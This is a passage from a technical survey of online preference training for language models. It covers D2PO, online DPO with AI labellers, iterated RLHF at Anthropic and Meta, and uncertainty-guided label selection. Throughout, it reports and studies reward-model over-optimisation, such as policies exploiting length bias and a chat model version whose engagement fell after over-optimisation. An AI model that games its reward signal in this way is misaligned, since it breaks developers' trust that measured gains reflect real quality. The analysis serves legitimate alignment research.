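
average gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2K)

At K = 2 the policy can gain at most two standard deviations, and raising that limit to four requires K = 8. This holds even for a perfect reward model. The same argument with the sign of the reward reversed shows that the loss cannot exceed s · √(2K). A limit on KL divergence therefore puts the same cap on the harm a bad reward model can do and the good an accurate one can do.

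One recommendation is to let the allowed divergence, K, grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant labels. If every label is relevant to every prompt, that logarithm is 6.4 for 600 labels and 12.6 for 300,000, so this rule allows only about twice the divergence for 500 times as many labels. A smaller K misses possible improvement, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

Ackermann and colleagues found signs that an ordinary penalty can be too restrictive. They trained a 1-billion-parameter summarisation policy with PPO, and the gold reward model scored its summaries higher than the reference summaries in 59.6% of cases. When they kept the old reward model but measured the penalty from a more recent version of the policy, the figure rose to 67.5%. The policy could evidently still improve before the old reward model's errors outweighed the benefit, though each result comes from a single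 run. Tuning β improved ordinary PPO too, but no value they tried matched the gold score of their full method, which also reweights the old labels to fit the current policy.

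## Online DPO with a reward model updated during training

In its simplest form, online DPO repeats three steps: the policy generates two responses to a prompt, a labeller picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. The training step treats the pair and its label as fixed data, so the loss is the same as in offline DPO. Labels are hard to supply because every new pair needs one and training takes many thousands of pairs. Early versions used a large language model or a fixed preference model as the labeller. D2PO instead collects a small number of outside labels, trains a separate reward model on them, and uses that model to label the remaining pairs.

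### A language model that labels every pair

Guo and colleagues call their version online AI feedback. They trained PaLM 2-XS as the policy on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, and used a larger model, PaLM 2-L, to compare pairs of its responses. PaLM 2-L scored each pair in both orders, and they averaged the scores because the order of the responses can affect a language model's scores.

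On summarisation, offline DPO's performance improved at first, then dropped sharply at around step 3,500. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after step 4,000. Human raters compared the best checkpoint of each and preferred the online policy's summary in 64% of cases and the offline policy's in 8%. The rest were ties. Raters also preferred the online policy by 59% to 20% for helpfulness and by 60% to 4% for harmlessness. The online policy wrote longer responses, which raters often favour, but it also scored higher among responses of similar length.

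These comparisons changed the labeller as well as the timing of the labels, because offline DPO learned from human labels collected beforehand. The choice of labeller mattered a great deal, and fresh responses did not make up for a weak one. With PaLM 2-L as labeller, online DPO won 82% of summarisation comparisons against offline DPO, as judged by Gemini Pro. With PaLM 2-XS, it won only 36%, although human raters scored the two methods much closer, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5.

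Guo and colleagues also compared two versions of online DPO, both using fresh responses. One took its labels from a fixed reward model trained on PaLM 2-L's earlier judgements, and the other took them directly from PaLM 2-L. The version with the fixed reward model won less than 30% of the time. They suspect that the reward model generalised poorly as the policy's responses changed, though a reward model that had matched PaLM 2-L imperfectly from the start would also lose. They considered retraining it during the run, but expected this to complicate the pipeline and raise its cost.

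Asking a language model directly also lets developers change the goal by editing a prompt. When Guo and colleagues told the labeller to favour helpful and very short answers, the average response shrank from about 120 tokens to about 40. Quality fell from 4.08 to 3.26, just above the SFT model's 3.19.

The method needs many labels. Guo and colleagues report that the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or about 256,000 samples. An AI judge can supply that many labels, but a single user or a small group of experts cannot.

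### A fixed preference model that labels successive batches

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published a recipe in *RLHF Workflow* for groups that cannot afford human raters. They trained a preference model on a mixture of public datasets, then ran iterative DPO with this model as the labeller instead of people. They trained each new policy on all the data collected so far. They conjecture that this works because a model that judges responses usually generalises better than a model that writes them.

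Their best labeller, a pairwise model built on LLaMA-3-8B, picked the right response in 98% of ordinary chat comparisons on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, but in only 66% of the hard chat comparisons. RewardBench is a fixed test set, so neither figure measures how well the labeller would judge the policy's later responses.

Results from a similar loop suggest that most of the benefit comes early. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reports three rounds of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with PairRM, a ready-made reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, as the labeller. PairRM ranked each new response together with two existing ones, and DPO trained on the best and worst of the three. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of instruction following, rose from 22.9% to 30.9% after one round. It was 33.9%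 after the second round and 33.2% after the third. Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the final result of a related method from 34.7% to 39.2%, so the labeller's quality was partly limiting the results.

Another limit is that when both responses in a pair come from the policy, the preferred one is only as good as the policy can already write. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that better preferred responses consistently improved DPO, while the quality of the rejected responses made little difference. They also show that, in a simplified setting, keeping a fixed set of excellent preferred responses and generating only the rejected ones online essentially reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

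### How D2PO divides the labels

In D2PO (discriminator-guided DPO), the discriminator is by default an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that, when labels are scarce, a model can learn to judge responses sooner than it can learn to write good ones. The reward model should therefore improve more from each outside label than the policy does, and it can then label new pairs to train the policy.

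Before the loop starts, they train the reward model and the policy on the same 1,600 labelled pairs. Let P be the number of further outside labels they can afford, N the number of pairs the policy will train on with silver labels, and T the number of times they collect outside labels. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, and the pair goes into a pool of candidates.
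2. The reward model scores both responses. The higher score decides the silver label.
3. The policy takes a DPO step on that label.
4. After every N/T pairs, the P/T pairs with the smallest difference between scores go from the pool to the outside labeller.
5. The reward model takes a Bradley-Terry step on each outside label, and the policy takes a DPO step on it.
6. The pool is emptied, and the loop returns to the first step.

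In the Word Collector task, N/T was 32 and P/T was 2. In each round, the policy trained on 32 pairs with silver labels, the outside source labelled two of those pairs, and the reward model learned from those two labels before labelling the next 32 pairs. With a budget of 4,000 outside labels, there were 2,000 rounds and 64,000 silver labels.

### Why silver labels never train the reward model

A silver label contains nothing that the reward model did not already predict. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to response A beating response B, and q the share of raters who actually prefer A. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the score gap up by 1 − p if the label favours A, and down by p if it favours B. With outside labels, the average push is

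q · (1 − p) − (1 − q) · p = q − p

The gap therefore moves towards the raters' preference and stops when p equals q. When p is above one half, a silver label favours A, so the push is 1 − p regardless of the raters' preference. Training on silver labels would make the reward model more certain of every ranking it already had, including the wrong ones.

In the earlier length example, which compared a 300-word response with a 250-word one, p was 0.78 and q was 0.32. Outside labels would push the score gap down with an average strength of 0.46, while silver labels would push it up with a strength of 0.22. D2PO's main experiments use at least 16 times as many silver labels as outside labels.

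The policy can learn from silver labels as long as the reward model ranks pairs correctly more often than the policy's implicit reward does. The policy also learns the reward model's mistakes, but later outside labels can correct the reward model, which can then correct the policy.

### Results with a limited number of outside labels

Singhal and colleagues tested D2PO on four artificial tasks with known scoring rules and on chat. For chat, the gold reward was either GPT-4's ratings or an existing reward model, Eurus. The table's counts of outside labels do not include the initial 1,600.

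| Task | What earns reward | Policy | Outside labels | Silver labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | Different nouns in a 50-token response | OPT, 125 million parameters | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Word Collector | Each of 30 chosen words that appears | OPT, 125 million | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Contrastive Distillation | Text that a larger model finds likely and a smaller one finds unlikely | OPT, 125 million | 2,000 | 64,000 |
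| Maths | A worked solution close to the correct one | OPT, 1.3 billion | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Chat, GPT-4 labels | GPT-4's score from 1 to 5 | Llama 2, 7 billion | 500 | About 6,400 |
| Chat, Eurus labels | The Eurus reward model's score | Llama 2, 7 billion | Up to 3,000 | Up to 48,000 |

The main comparison was between D2PO and direct labelling, which applies the same number of outside labels to the policy's fresh responses but uses no reward model or silver labels. D2PO reached a higher reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, and reached the maximum sooner on Unique Nouns. It had no clear advantage on maths. Each curve averages three runs. Given the same total number of outside labels, D2PO and direct labelling both did much better than offline DPO and online DPO with a fixed reward model.

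D2PO's most quoted saving in labels is on Word Collector, where it reportedly reached a reward of about 35 with 100 outside labels, while direct labelling needed 300. The task name must be wrong, because Word Collector's maximum reward is 30, and direct labelling reached only 16.2 there with all 4,000 labels. The result probably comes from Unique Nouns, where example responses score as high as 40. The comparison also excludes the 1,600 labels that both methods used at the start. With those included, D2PO used 1,700 labels and direct labelling used 1,900, a saving of about a tenth instead of two thirds.

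D2PO might do better only because it takes more training steps. Singhal and colleagues checked this on Word Collector by letting direct labelling reuse each batch of labels. The final reward was 12.1 with one pass over each batch, 16.2 with four, 12.3 with eight, and 2.1 with sixteen, which matched D2PO's number of policy updates. Mixing in labels from earlier batches did not help. Repeating a few labels therefore works less well than training on many new pairs, even if a reward model labels the new pairs imperfectly.

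The artificial rewards measure how quickly training can steer a policy, and have little to do with good writing. In the Unique Nouns task, one response to a request for a time-tracking app scored 40 even though it was a string of unrelated nouns. The scoring rules are perfectly consistent and, for the two word-counting tasks, very simple, so a reward model may need far fewer labels to learn them than to learn human preferences.

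The chat tests are closer to real use but much smaller. Each run used 500 GPT-4 labels, which cost $60, and D2PO's reward rose more than direct labelling's on that budget. The plotted reward is a moving average over 50 training responses, not a score on a fixed set of test prompts. With Eurus as the labeller, D2PO also did better on 200 held-out prompts. In both tests, the model that supplied the labels also judged the results.

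Results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate check, were mixed. Length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo ranged from about 6% to 10%, and D2PO beat direct labelling with one source of labels but lost with the other. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their gold rewards and AlpacaEval's standard. That is plausible, but it means the evidence for better chat responses rests on the two rewards that D2PO was trained to raise.

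### How accurate the reward model stays

Singhal and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy at several points in training. They sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and counted how often the reward model and the gold reward scored the same response higher, excluding ties. A fixed reward model trained on 50,000 labels became less accurate on most tasks. On some, including Word Collector and maths, its accuracy at times fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

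With only a few thousand labels in total, D2PO's reward model stayed more accurate than chance, and on some tasks its accuracy improved. It was also often more accurate than the policy's implicit reward, so the policy could still learn from its silver labels. The reward model from the start of training usually did worse on the same responses, but it had seen only the first 1,600 labels, so this comparison alone doesn't show whether fresher labels or more labels made the difference. The accuracy of the model with 50,000 labels declined, which is better evidence that the problem was not a lack of labels. In the chat test with Eurus, updating the reward model improved its accuracy mainly early in training, and by less than on the artificial tasks.

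If a silver label is right with probability a, it moves the policy the wrong way with probability 1 − a, so its average effect is roughly 2a − 1 times that of a correct label. At 60% accuracy, the 16 silver labels that accompany each outside label on Word Collector are therefore worth about three correct ones, and at 50% they are worth nothing. This estimate assumes that errors are random, so it understates the harm from a consistent bias, such as overrating length.

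An accurate reward model also helps developers decide when to stop training. Singhal and colleagues chose their D2PO chat checkpoint by the updated reward model's score, which they found tracked the gold reward well.

### PPO updates and the policy as its own judge

The choice of DPO over PPO rests on a separate experiment with fixed reward models and 50,000 labels. Final gold rewards were as follows, with higher numbers better throughout:

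| Method | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 12 | 6.9 | 0.08 | −17.1 |
| PPO, fixed reward model | 24.9 | 6.7 | −0.20 | −13.2 |
| Online DPO, fixed reward model | 33.2 | 7.8 | 0.22 | −3.5 |

Online DPO did best on all four tasks, and PPO did worse than offline DPO on two of them. However, PPO is sensitive to its settings, and the experiment covered only small models. The experiment also used a fixed reward model, so it doesn't establish that DPO is the better choice when the reward model is updated during training.

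Singhal and colleagues also varied the model that gave the silver labels. Ranking the pairs by the implicit reward of a separate model, trained with DPO on the outside labels, worked about as well overall as using a Bradley-Terry reward model. Using the policy's own implicit reward was much less reliable. Training failed to converge on Unique Nouns and maths and did poorly on Word Collector. The likely reason is the feedback described above, in which the policy trains on its own silver labels and therefore on its own ranking errors.

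The exception was Contrastive Distillation, where the policy was the best judge of the three. The gold reward on that task has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, a difference between two models' log-probabilities, so it may have been unusually easy for a policy to represent.

The separate reward model also adapted faster in a small side test. After five labels on new responses, its accuracy on similar pairs rose from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns and from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation. The DPO-trained model's accuracy did not change on either task, even after 50 labels. Each test set had 250 pairs, so the sampling error is about three points, and the changes of one or two points on Word Collector may be noise. In a larger system with a different training algorithm, Asghari and colleagues likewise found that methods without a reward model were not competitive with online RLHF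 that updates one.

### Choosing which pairs to label

D2PO sends the pairs with the closest scores to the outside labeller, on the assumption that the reward model is least certain about them. Singhal and colleagues found that choosing pairs at random generally did just as well, and they used random selection for Contrastive Distillation because it worked better there.

The length example suggests one reason. A reward model that scores responses by length alone is least certain about responses of almost equal length, and labels on those pairs provide little information about whether longer responses are better. At the old model's weight of 2.5, a label on two responses 50 words apart carries about 18 times as much statistical information about the weight as a label on two responses 10 words apart. Choosing pairs with close scores also excludes those that the reward model ranks confidently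 but wrongly, where a correction would help most.

The opposite rule has not done better. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested online DPO with a method that picks prompts with varied responses, then picks the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The method did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. It did seem to prevent some failures. With the smallest Gemma model and a safety reward model as labeller, random selection lowered average benchmark accuracy by almost 10 points, with large variation between runs, while the selective method left it unchanged.

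*Reviving The Classics* (2025) supports careful selection of pairs, at least for training the reward model itself. It used D-optimal design, a classical statistical method for choosing the set of comparisons that together give the most precise estimate of a model's parameters. The resulting reward models were consistently better at ranking responses and picking the best of several than those trained with other selection methods. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining also helped, which is consistent with D2PO's frequent updates. The reward model was a small network on top of fixed text representations, so it could be retrained within minutes. A better reward model in that setting may not lead to a better policy in online DPO, where the policy's own sampling already supplies varied and relevant pairs.

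### Later tests of the idea

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* independently tested D2PO and found no advantage over a good off-the-shelf reward model. It replaced PairRM with a reward model trained as in D2PO. After three rounds, the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 22.03%, against 22.19% with PairRM. The paper lists the policy as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the PairRM figures are identical to its results for Zephyr-7B, so the policy was probably Zephyr. It also doesn't report how many new outside labels the reward model received. The result suggests that D2PO is most useful when no suitable reward model exists, as with a new task or an unusual group of raters.

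Ye and Benton (2026) studied expert labels more closely in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They kept the updated reward model but trained the policy with GRPO instead of DPO. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments, with stronger Claude models standing in for the human expert. The expert wrote a detailed assessment of one response and scored that response, rather than comparing two. Every few hundred steps, Ye and Benton collected assessments of the policy's latest responses and fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce them.

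For the research plans, training with the updated reward model gave the same improvement as training directly on the expert's scores, with a tenth as many expert assessments. For the stories, it needed a third as many, and it reached about 80% of the improvement with up to 20 times fewer. A reward model that learned only the scores, without the written reasoning, was much easier to over-optimise. Changing the reward model's prompt instead of its parameters achieved at most about 35% of the improvement, with little further gain after the first change.

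Training against the unadapted models achieved 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for research plans before quality fell. Those models had learned nothing from the expert, so the difference reflects both the initial expert training and the later updates. Direct training on stories took roughly 150,000 assessments, and even a third of that is about 50,000, far more than a few human specialists could write.

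In the experiments that changed only the reward model's prompt, Ye and Benton also tried to choose more informative responses for the expert. They tried the responses on which the reward model's repeated scores varied most and those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but neither worked better than a random sample.

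## Online PPO and related policy-gradient methods with an updated reward model

D2PO trains its policy with DPO steps, but an updated reward model can also score responses for PPO, REINFORCE or GRPO. These algorithms already generate fresh responses throughout training, so developers only have to add outside labels and train the reward model on them. They can do this in rounds, keeping the reward model frozen while the policy trains, or after every small batch of responses.

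### Updating in rounds

Ziegler and colleagues proposed working in rounds as a compromise. In each round, developers collect labels on the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model, and then train the policy against it. They usually refit from the reward model's original starting point, on a dataset that includes the new labels.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran this loop at Anthropic roughly weekly for about five weeks, with 52-billion-parameter language models. They had found that reward models became unreliable at high scores. In one test, they split their labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training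 gave higher scores than the other. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a lack of labels on high-scoring responses. A policy trained to score highly would produce more of these responses to label.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" used 44,000 helpfulness labels on responses from the starting model, 52,000 on responses from a version that usually wrote 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward, and 22,000 on responses mostly from policies trained each week. Each week, the researchers mixed the new labels with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies instead of continuing to train the existing ones. Policy training tends to narrow the range of responses, which would make the labels less varied, so they let raters talk to several versions of the policy at once.

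Raters clearly preferred the resulting policies to ones trained without the weekly labels. But the weekly policies also had about 20% more labels and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues then compared two policies trained with identical settings and about 44,000 labels each. One dataset came entirely from the starting model, and the other was an even mix of the three sources. Raters again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. This is good evidence that the choice of responses to label matters, even when the number of labels is fixed. It doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed, because they supplied only a third of the mix. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their raters improved over the project, which would favour the later labels.

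The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of pairs from the starting model, 70% from the best-of-16 version and 67% from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues read this decline as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. The decline does not mean that the reward model got worse over time, because the same reward model produced all three figures.

Meta used a similar schedule on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model and weekly batches of labels that totaled about 1.4 million comparisons. Before training each version, Meta collected labels on the latest model's responses to keep the reward model accurate. Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the policy only with rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several responses to each prompt and was fine-tuned on the one with the highest reward. After that, Meta followed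 rejection sampling with PPO.

The third version trained only on responses sampled from the second, and it became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then included the best responses from all earlier versions. The paper reports that this solved the problem but gives no figures. Because the labels became more numerous and fresher at the same time, we cannot tell from the project's steady progress which of the two changes mattered.

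### What recent reports disclose

The fullest recent account, *CharacterFlywheel* by Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), covers another Meta product. They developed 15 versions of a chat model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between January 2024 and April 2025. In each cycle they sampled recent conversations, had annotators compare pairs of responses, trained new reward models, and used these to train the next version. They began with online DPO and later switched to a variant of GRPO, which produced more engagement in live tests. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both the breadth and the depth of user engagement in week-long randomised tests.

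Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. However, one failure and three successes are little evidence for an exact threshold.

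Version 12 shows that training a new reward model in every cycle does not prevent over-optimisation within a cycle, when the reward model is frozen. The live tests are unusual because they measure real users' behaviour instead of a model's judgement. But people may spend more time with a chatbot without getting better responses, so higher engagement is only weak evidence of quality.

Other recent reports describe simpler arrangements. In *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers train a reward model on human preference data, then train the policy against it with GRPO and a relatively strong KL penalty. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses no new human labels. An openly available reward model with 8 billion parameters scores the policy's fresh responses to prompts from the dataset that Anthropic released after the weekly experiments. The recipe doesn't use that dataset's preference labels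 for training.

### Which labels to keep and where to restart the policy

Developers who work in rounds have to decide whether to fit the reward model to all the labels so far or only the latest ones, and whether to restart the policy from the SFT model or continue from its last version. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared these options over four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of raters. In each round they collected labels for 1,000 prompts and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every configuration eight times.

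Pooling all the labels worked best, but by the fourth round the pooled dataset was four times as large as the alternatives, so its advantage may come from its size. The runs that used only the latest 1,000 labels are better evidence that fresh labels help, because their reward model had no more data than the first-round model. Their policy still had a positive gold score at KL divergences above 200, where the first-round policy's score had fallen below zero. Drawing 1,000 labels evenly from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest.

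Keeping the old reward models did not work as well as keeping the old labels. With the smallest reward models, averaging the scores or parameters of all the reward models so far did no better than using the latest one alone. Ensembles performed nearly as well as pooling the labels only when the reward models had 160 million parameters.

Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable way to begin a round. Policies that continued from their last version often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their responses had also become less varied, which left less for further training to select from. A compromise, blending the policy's parameters from the start and end of the previous round, gave steady improvement but did not fix the runs with the worst over-optimisation.

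The experiments may make continuing without a restart from the SFT model look worse than necessary. With β at 0.0001, a KL divergence of 200 reduced the policy's reward by only 0.02 points, so almost nothing restrained the policy in the first round. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for developers who do not restart. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after four. Projections that assume the same gain from every round, such as the one based on Gao and colleagues' curve, are therefore too optimistic.

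The length example shows how the two choices interact. Suppose that each round of training lengthens the policy's responses by 50 words for every unit of the reward model's weight w. The SFT model's responses average 75 words and give w = 2.5, so the first round lengthens them by 125 words, to an average of 200, which is the best length. Raters no longer prefer the longer response in these new pairs, so the new labels alone would give w = 0. The later rounds then depend on the developers' choices:

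- **Latest labels, restart from the SFT model:** a weight of 0 leaves the policy at 75 words. Labels on those responses give w = 2.5 again, and the policy alternates between 75 and 200 words indefinitely.
- **All labels, restart from the SFT model:** the second reward model has a weight of about 1.1. Over further rounds, the average length settles near 137 words.
- **Latest labels, continue from the last policy:** the policy stays at 200 words.

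Pooling removes the swings, but a policy that restarts every round and can move only a limited distance each time never reaches the best length. Continuing instead of restarting does best here because the example leaves out lasting damage such as lost variety. Wolf and colleagues connect this kind of instability to research on performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later learn from. Repeated refitting reliably settles if certain conditions hold. One is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy, which PPO does not generally guarantee.

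### Updating after every batch

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replaced rounds with small, continual updates. Their policy is a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and the reward model starts as a copy of it with a new output layer. In the basic online version, one batch works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, choosing each token from the five most probable ones.
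2. The outside labeller compares two of the 16 responses to each prompt, picked at random. This produces 64 labels.
3. The reward model takes one training step on those labels.
4. The updated reward model scores the responses. For each prompt, the policy trains on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts. It trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each, and on the second-highest and second-lowest, without any new labels.

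The outside labeller has therefore labelled only 64 of every 256 pairs the policy trains on. Even for those 64, the policy's training step uses the reward model's prediction, so the labels affect the policy only through the reward model. In D2PO, by contrast, the policy also takes a DPO step directly on each outside label.

### The policy update

Let p be the reward model's predicted probability that raters prefer response y to response y′. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy's parameters move along

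(p − 1/2 + ε) · ∇log π(y | x)

This is a form of REINFORCE with p as the reward and 1/2 as the baseline. Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. It is unrelated to the ε in PPO's clipping. The policy trains on each pair in both orders, so each response is used as y.

Suppose that p is 0.7 and ε is 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration:

| Response being trained | Predicted probability that it wins | Signal without ε | Signal with ε |
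|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured response | 0.7 | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Other response | 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The favoured response becomes more probable and the other less probable in both cases. The nudge leaves the difference between the two signals at 0.40 but makes their sum positive. If p is between 0.45 and 0.55, the nudge makes both signals positive.

Without the nudge, the policy's win rate eventually collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues describe as a common problem in earlier online methods. They could avoid the collapse by going back to an earlier version of the policy, or delay it by lowering the learning rate, but either way the final policy was worse. With the nudge, training stayed stable at the original learning rate.

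They do not explain the collapse. One plausible cause, which some researchers also suspect in DPO, is that when a negative signal lowers a response's probability, the lost probability goes to text that nobody has judged. A positive total keeps more probability on the kinds of response that the policy samples.

In textbook REINFORCE, however, the nudge would make no difference on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not. It can matter here because the training responses are not ordinary samples from the policy. The five-token limit excludes improbable tokens, and three quarters of the training pairs contain responses chosen for especially high or low scores.

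The KL penalty uses a moving reference model, called the anchor, in place of the SFT model. After each update, the anchor's parameters become

η · (old anchor) + (1 − η) · (current policy)

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.99, for example, the policy from 100 updates ago has about 37% as much weight in the anchor as the latest one. The anchor follows the policy at a distance, so the penalty limits how quickly the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves from the SFT model. That would be risky with a fixed reward model, but here new labels keep covering the policy's latest responses. Nie and colleagues also use a moving average of earlier checkpoints as their reference.

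Asghari and colleagues also reverse the direction of the usual KL penalty, averaging over the anchor's token probabilities instead of the policy's. The penalty is then especially large when the policy gives very little probability to a token that is likely under the anchor, which should help preserve variety.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

The uncertainty-guided version uses an ensemble of 100 reward heads to pick which pair to label, rather than choosing at random. Each head is a small network that turns the language model's internal state into a score, combining a random part that never changes with a part that learns from the labels. Training brings the heads' predictions together where there are many relevant labels, while the random parts keep them apart elsewhere. The heads share one language model, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

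Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For every pair, each of the 100 heads predicts the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other, and the algorithm sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Suppose all the heads predict 0.5 for one pair, while for another, half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is zero for the first and 0.16 for the second. If the heads are right about the first pair, raters are evenly split and one more label would barely improve the reward model. A label on the second pair gives evidence about which half of the heads is wrong.

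D2PO's rule of choosing the pair with the closest scores cannot separate these cases, which may be one reason it did no better than random selection. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The method builds on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which found that choosing comparisons by the reward model's uncertainty greatly reduced the number of labels needed. That paper updated only the reward model, not the language model.

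*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts need outside labels, though it trains the policy with DPO. The policy generates 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the best one. Prompts with widely split votes go to the outside labeller. For the rest, the ensemble supplies silver labels, which are used to train the policy but never the reward models. The method also discards pairs for which the ensemble predicts a nearly even split.

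In tests with models of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, AERO achieved higher win rates than online DPO with the same number of outside labels. It also beat SEA, an earlier method that uses an ensemble to choose responses, by a smaller margin. The same reward model supplied the outside labels and determined the win rates, so the results mainly measure how efficiently each method learned that model's preferences.

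### Label savings and the 1,000-fold projection

Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of RLHF with similar policies, reward models and update rules:

| Version | Pairs that the labeller compares | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Random pairs from the SFT model | Trained once | Trained once, against the finished reward model |
| Periodic | Random pairs from the last round's policy | Retrained on all labels after every 25,600 | Retrained from the SFT model in each round |
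| Online | Random pairs from the current policy | Updated after every 64 labels | Updated after every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | The current policy's most uncertain pairs | As in the online version, with 100 extra heads | As in the online version |

On 1,000 new prompts, all three alternatives had much higher win rates against the SFT model than offline RLHF did. The uncertainty-guided version did best, and it needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000.

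That headline comparison at 20,000 labels does not test periodic updating, because Asghari and colleagues chose rounds of 25,600 labels and the periodic version had not finished its first. They note that shorter rounds improve periodic RLHF, so using them might have narrowed the gap, but each extra round takes more compute because both models must be retrained.

They also project that the saving would grow to 1,000-fold, with 1 million uncertainty-guided labels matching 1 billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation, not a measured result. They fitted the following curve separately to each of the two methods:

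win rate after n labels = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining gap to 100% closes. The projection for offline RLHF extends to 5,000 times the 200,000 labels used in the experiment. If the saving grows from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at 1 million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided version as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

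The curve also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which is unlikely. The SFT model already gives the best possible answer to some prompts, such as simple questions about sentiment, and a new policy can at best tie on those. If the curves level off at different win rates, the projected saving is meaningless.

The tenfold saving was measured with simulated preferences, so it may not carry over to human raters. A gold reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, sampled each preference label from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same model also judged the final policies.

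Human raters would also slow the process down. Collecting 20,000 labels takes about 313 batches, and policy training has to pause while each one is labeled. If each batch took 30 minutes, roughly OpenAI's turnaround in 2019, 20,000 labels would take six and a half days and 200,000 would take about nine weeks.

Other researchers cannot easily check the results either. Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail to reproduce them, and they do not report the values of ε, β or η.

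### The cost of refitting on a growing dataset

Periodic updating takes more compute as labels accumulate, because the reward model trains on the old labels again in every round. With eight rounds of 25,600 labels each and one pass over the pooled labels per round, the reward model processes 4.5 times as many labels as it would if it saw each one once. If developers refitted it after every 64 labels, up to 200,000, it would process about 1,560 times as many.

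Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, estimate that if each round adds one label, accurately refitting the reward model at round t takes on the order of t · log t computation, because each optimisation step processes all t labels and the number of steps grows with log t. Asghari and colleagues avoid this computation by taking a single step on each new batch, but an ordinary gradient step doesn't account for how much information the earlier labels have already provided.

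Li and colleagues keep a compact summary of the earlier labels instead of the labels themselves. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, such as the values in a language model's last layer, and that only the weights θ are unknown. For each new label, let z be the difference between the two responses' features, p the predicted probability that the first response wins, and c the rater's choice, which is 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. Apart from a step that keeps the weights within a fixed range, the update is

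new θ = θ − s · M⁻¹ · (p − c) · z

The number s is a step size, and M is a matrix that records how much information the labels so far provide about each combination of features. Each label adds roughly p(1 − p) · zzᵀ to M. The more information earlier labels provide about a feature, the larger the corresponding part of M and the less a new label changes that feature's weight. The time per label and the storage stay constant as labels accumulate. Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in the weights that is tighter than earlier bounds for full refitting.

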